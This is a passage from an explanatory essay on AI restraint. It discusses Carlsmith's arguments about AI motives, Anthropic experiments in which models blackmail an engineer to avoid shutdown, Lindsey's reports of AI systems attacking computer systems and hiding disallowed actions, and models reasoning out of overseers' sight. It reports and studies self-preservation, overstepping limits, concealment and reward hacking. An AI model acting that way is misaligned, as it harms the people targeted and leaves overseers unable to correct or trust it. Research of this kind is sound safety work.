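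Carlsmith thinks that motives like these can be somewhat strange and still be safe. He compares them to programs that recognise cats in photographs. These programs make mistakes no human would make, but they are reliable enough to be useful. An AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might likewise refuse every dishonest action it has the chance to take.

The comparison is weaker when an AI also has a long-term task. An ordinary photo album contains few pictures that would fool the program, because nobody chose them to do so. But an AI under pressure to get results searches for actions that work, and some of the most effective may be ones its motives fail to rule out.

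Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and he describes several ways in which this could undermine their restraint:

- **Near substitutes.** An AI that won't lie may find something just as harmful that doesn't count as lying, such as misleading people with carefully chosen facts.
- **Too little weight.** An AI that dislikes lying may still lie if the reward is large enough.
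- **Too much weight.** An AI with an absolute ban on lying might hardly dare to speak, because any statement has some chance of being false.
- **Successors.** An AI that won't lie might build another one that will.

Carlsmith expects that restraints will need a finite weight, which developers must balance against usefulness. The weight needed also depends on the AI's opportunities. A moderate dislike of breaking rules might be enough to stop an AI that had few opportunities and a serious chance of failing. But if the AI could take over the world easily and in thousands of ways, almost any wish for power might be enough to make it try. He therefore wants developers to restrict what AI systems can do as well as shape what they want.

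He is most optimistic about systems capable enough to help with safety research but not vastly more capable than people. Relying on smarter-than-human AI systems to refuse power when their motives are strange seems "extremely dangerous" to him, though he thinks it might work.

### Can training teach restraint?

Anthropic has tested whether training can give a model motives that hold in unfamiliar situations. Its researchers put models in fictional dilemmas where an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests bear on whether an AI will use extreme means to reach its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of extra training for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

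| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people who face dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little without good reasons. The advice worked best, even though it was least like the test. In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, while in the test the AI had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

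In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models given the same later training could learn different values if they had first been trained on documents about different sets of principles.

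Training directly on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test, but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because training on the test made it a worse measure of safety.

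Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

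The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that carried over well and another that did not, and they tested only a few kinds of misbehaviour. They don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if other parts of the training reward it. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has since described tests in other simulated settings where models still did harmful things, such as altering records or hiding a code change. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but it covers much more of Claude's behaviour than the dilemmas do.

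The experiments are good evidence that training can make a model less willing to use extreme means, including in situations unlike its training, but weak evidence that this restraint would hold in an AI searching hard for a way around it. The unethical option in the dilemmas is easy to see, so the model only has to reject it. A stronger system might find an option that its training didn't cover and its examiners hadn't considered.

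Checking for this may also become harder. According to Lindsey, newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who rely on reading a model's reasoning may therefore miss when it starts to go too far. This is one reason his team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### The price of restraint

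Restraint often makes a system less effective. An agent that stops early gives up some reward, and a robot that asks permission has to wait for an answer. Carlsmith notes that an AI that won't break the law will find it harder to make money. Developers may therefore be tempted to loosen the restraint a little at a time.

The trading system shows why this could be hard to resist. Suppose the profits from human trading plans follow a normal distribution. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% earns 2.7 standard deviations more than the average plan. Narrowing the selection to the top 0.1% raises that to 3.4, and the developers would see the extra profit almost at once. The chance of a crash on each trade could rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but they would still have a 90% chance of making 100 trades without one. After such a run, the narrower selection would look safer and more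 profitable than it was, and they might narrow it again.

Competition would add to the temptation, because a firm that kept the stricter setting would earn less than its rivals until the crash. According to Marklund and colleagues, reducing the risk without giving up capability is an important open problem.

Restraint does not always make an AI less effective, however. In Qu and colleagues' tests of coding agents, the framework that asked before continuing had the lowest rates of overstepping and also completed slightly more tasks than the others. When restraint does have drawbacks, developers sometimes accept them, as OpenAI did when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

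Developers will probably find restraint easiest to maintain when it protects the customer who pays for it, for example by stopping an agent from deleting the customer's files. They gain less from restraint that only reduces the chance of a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.
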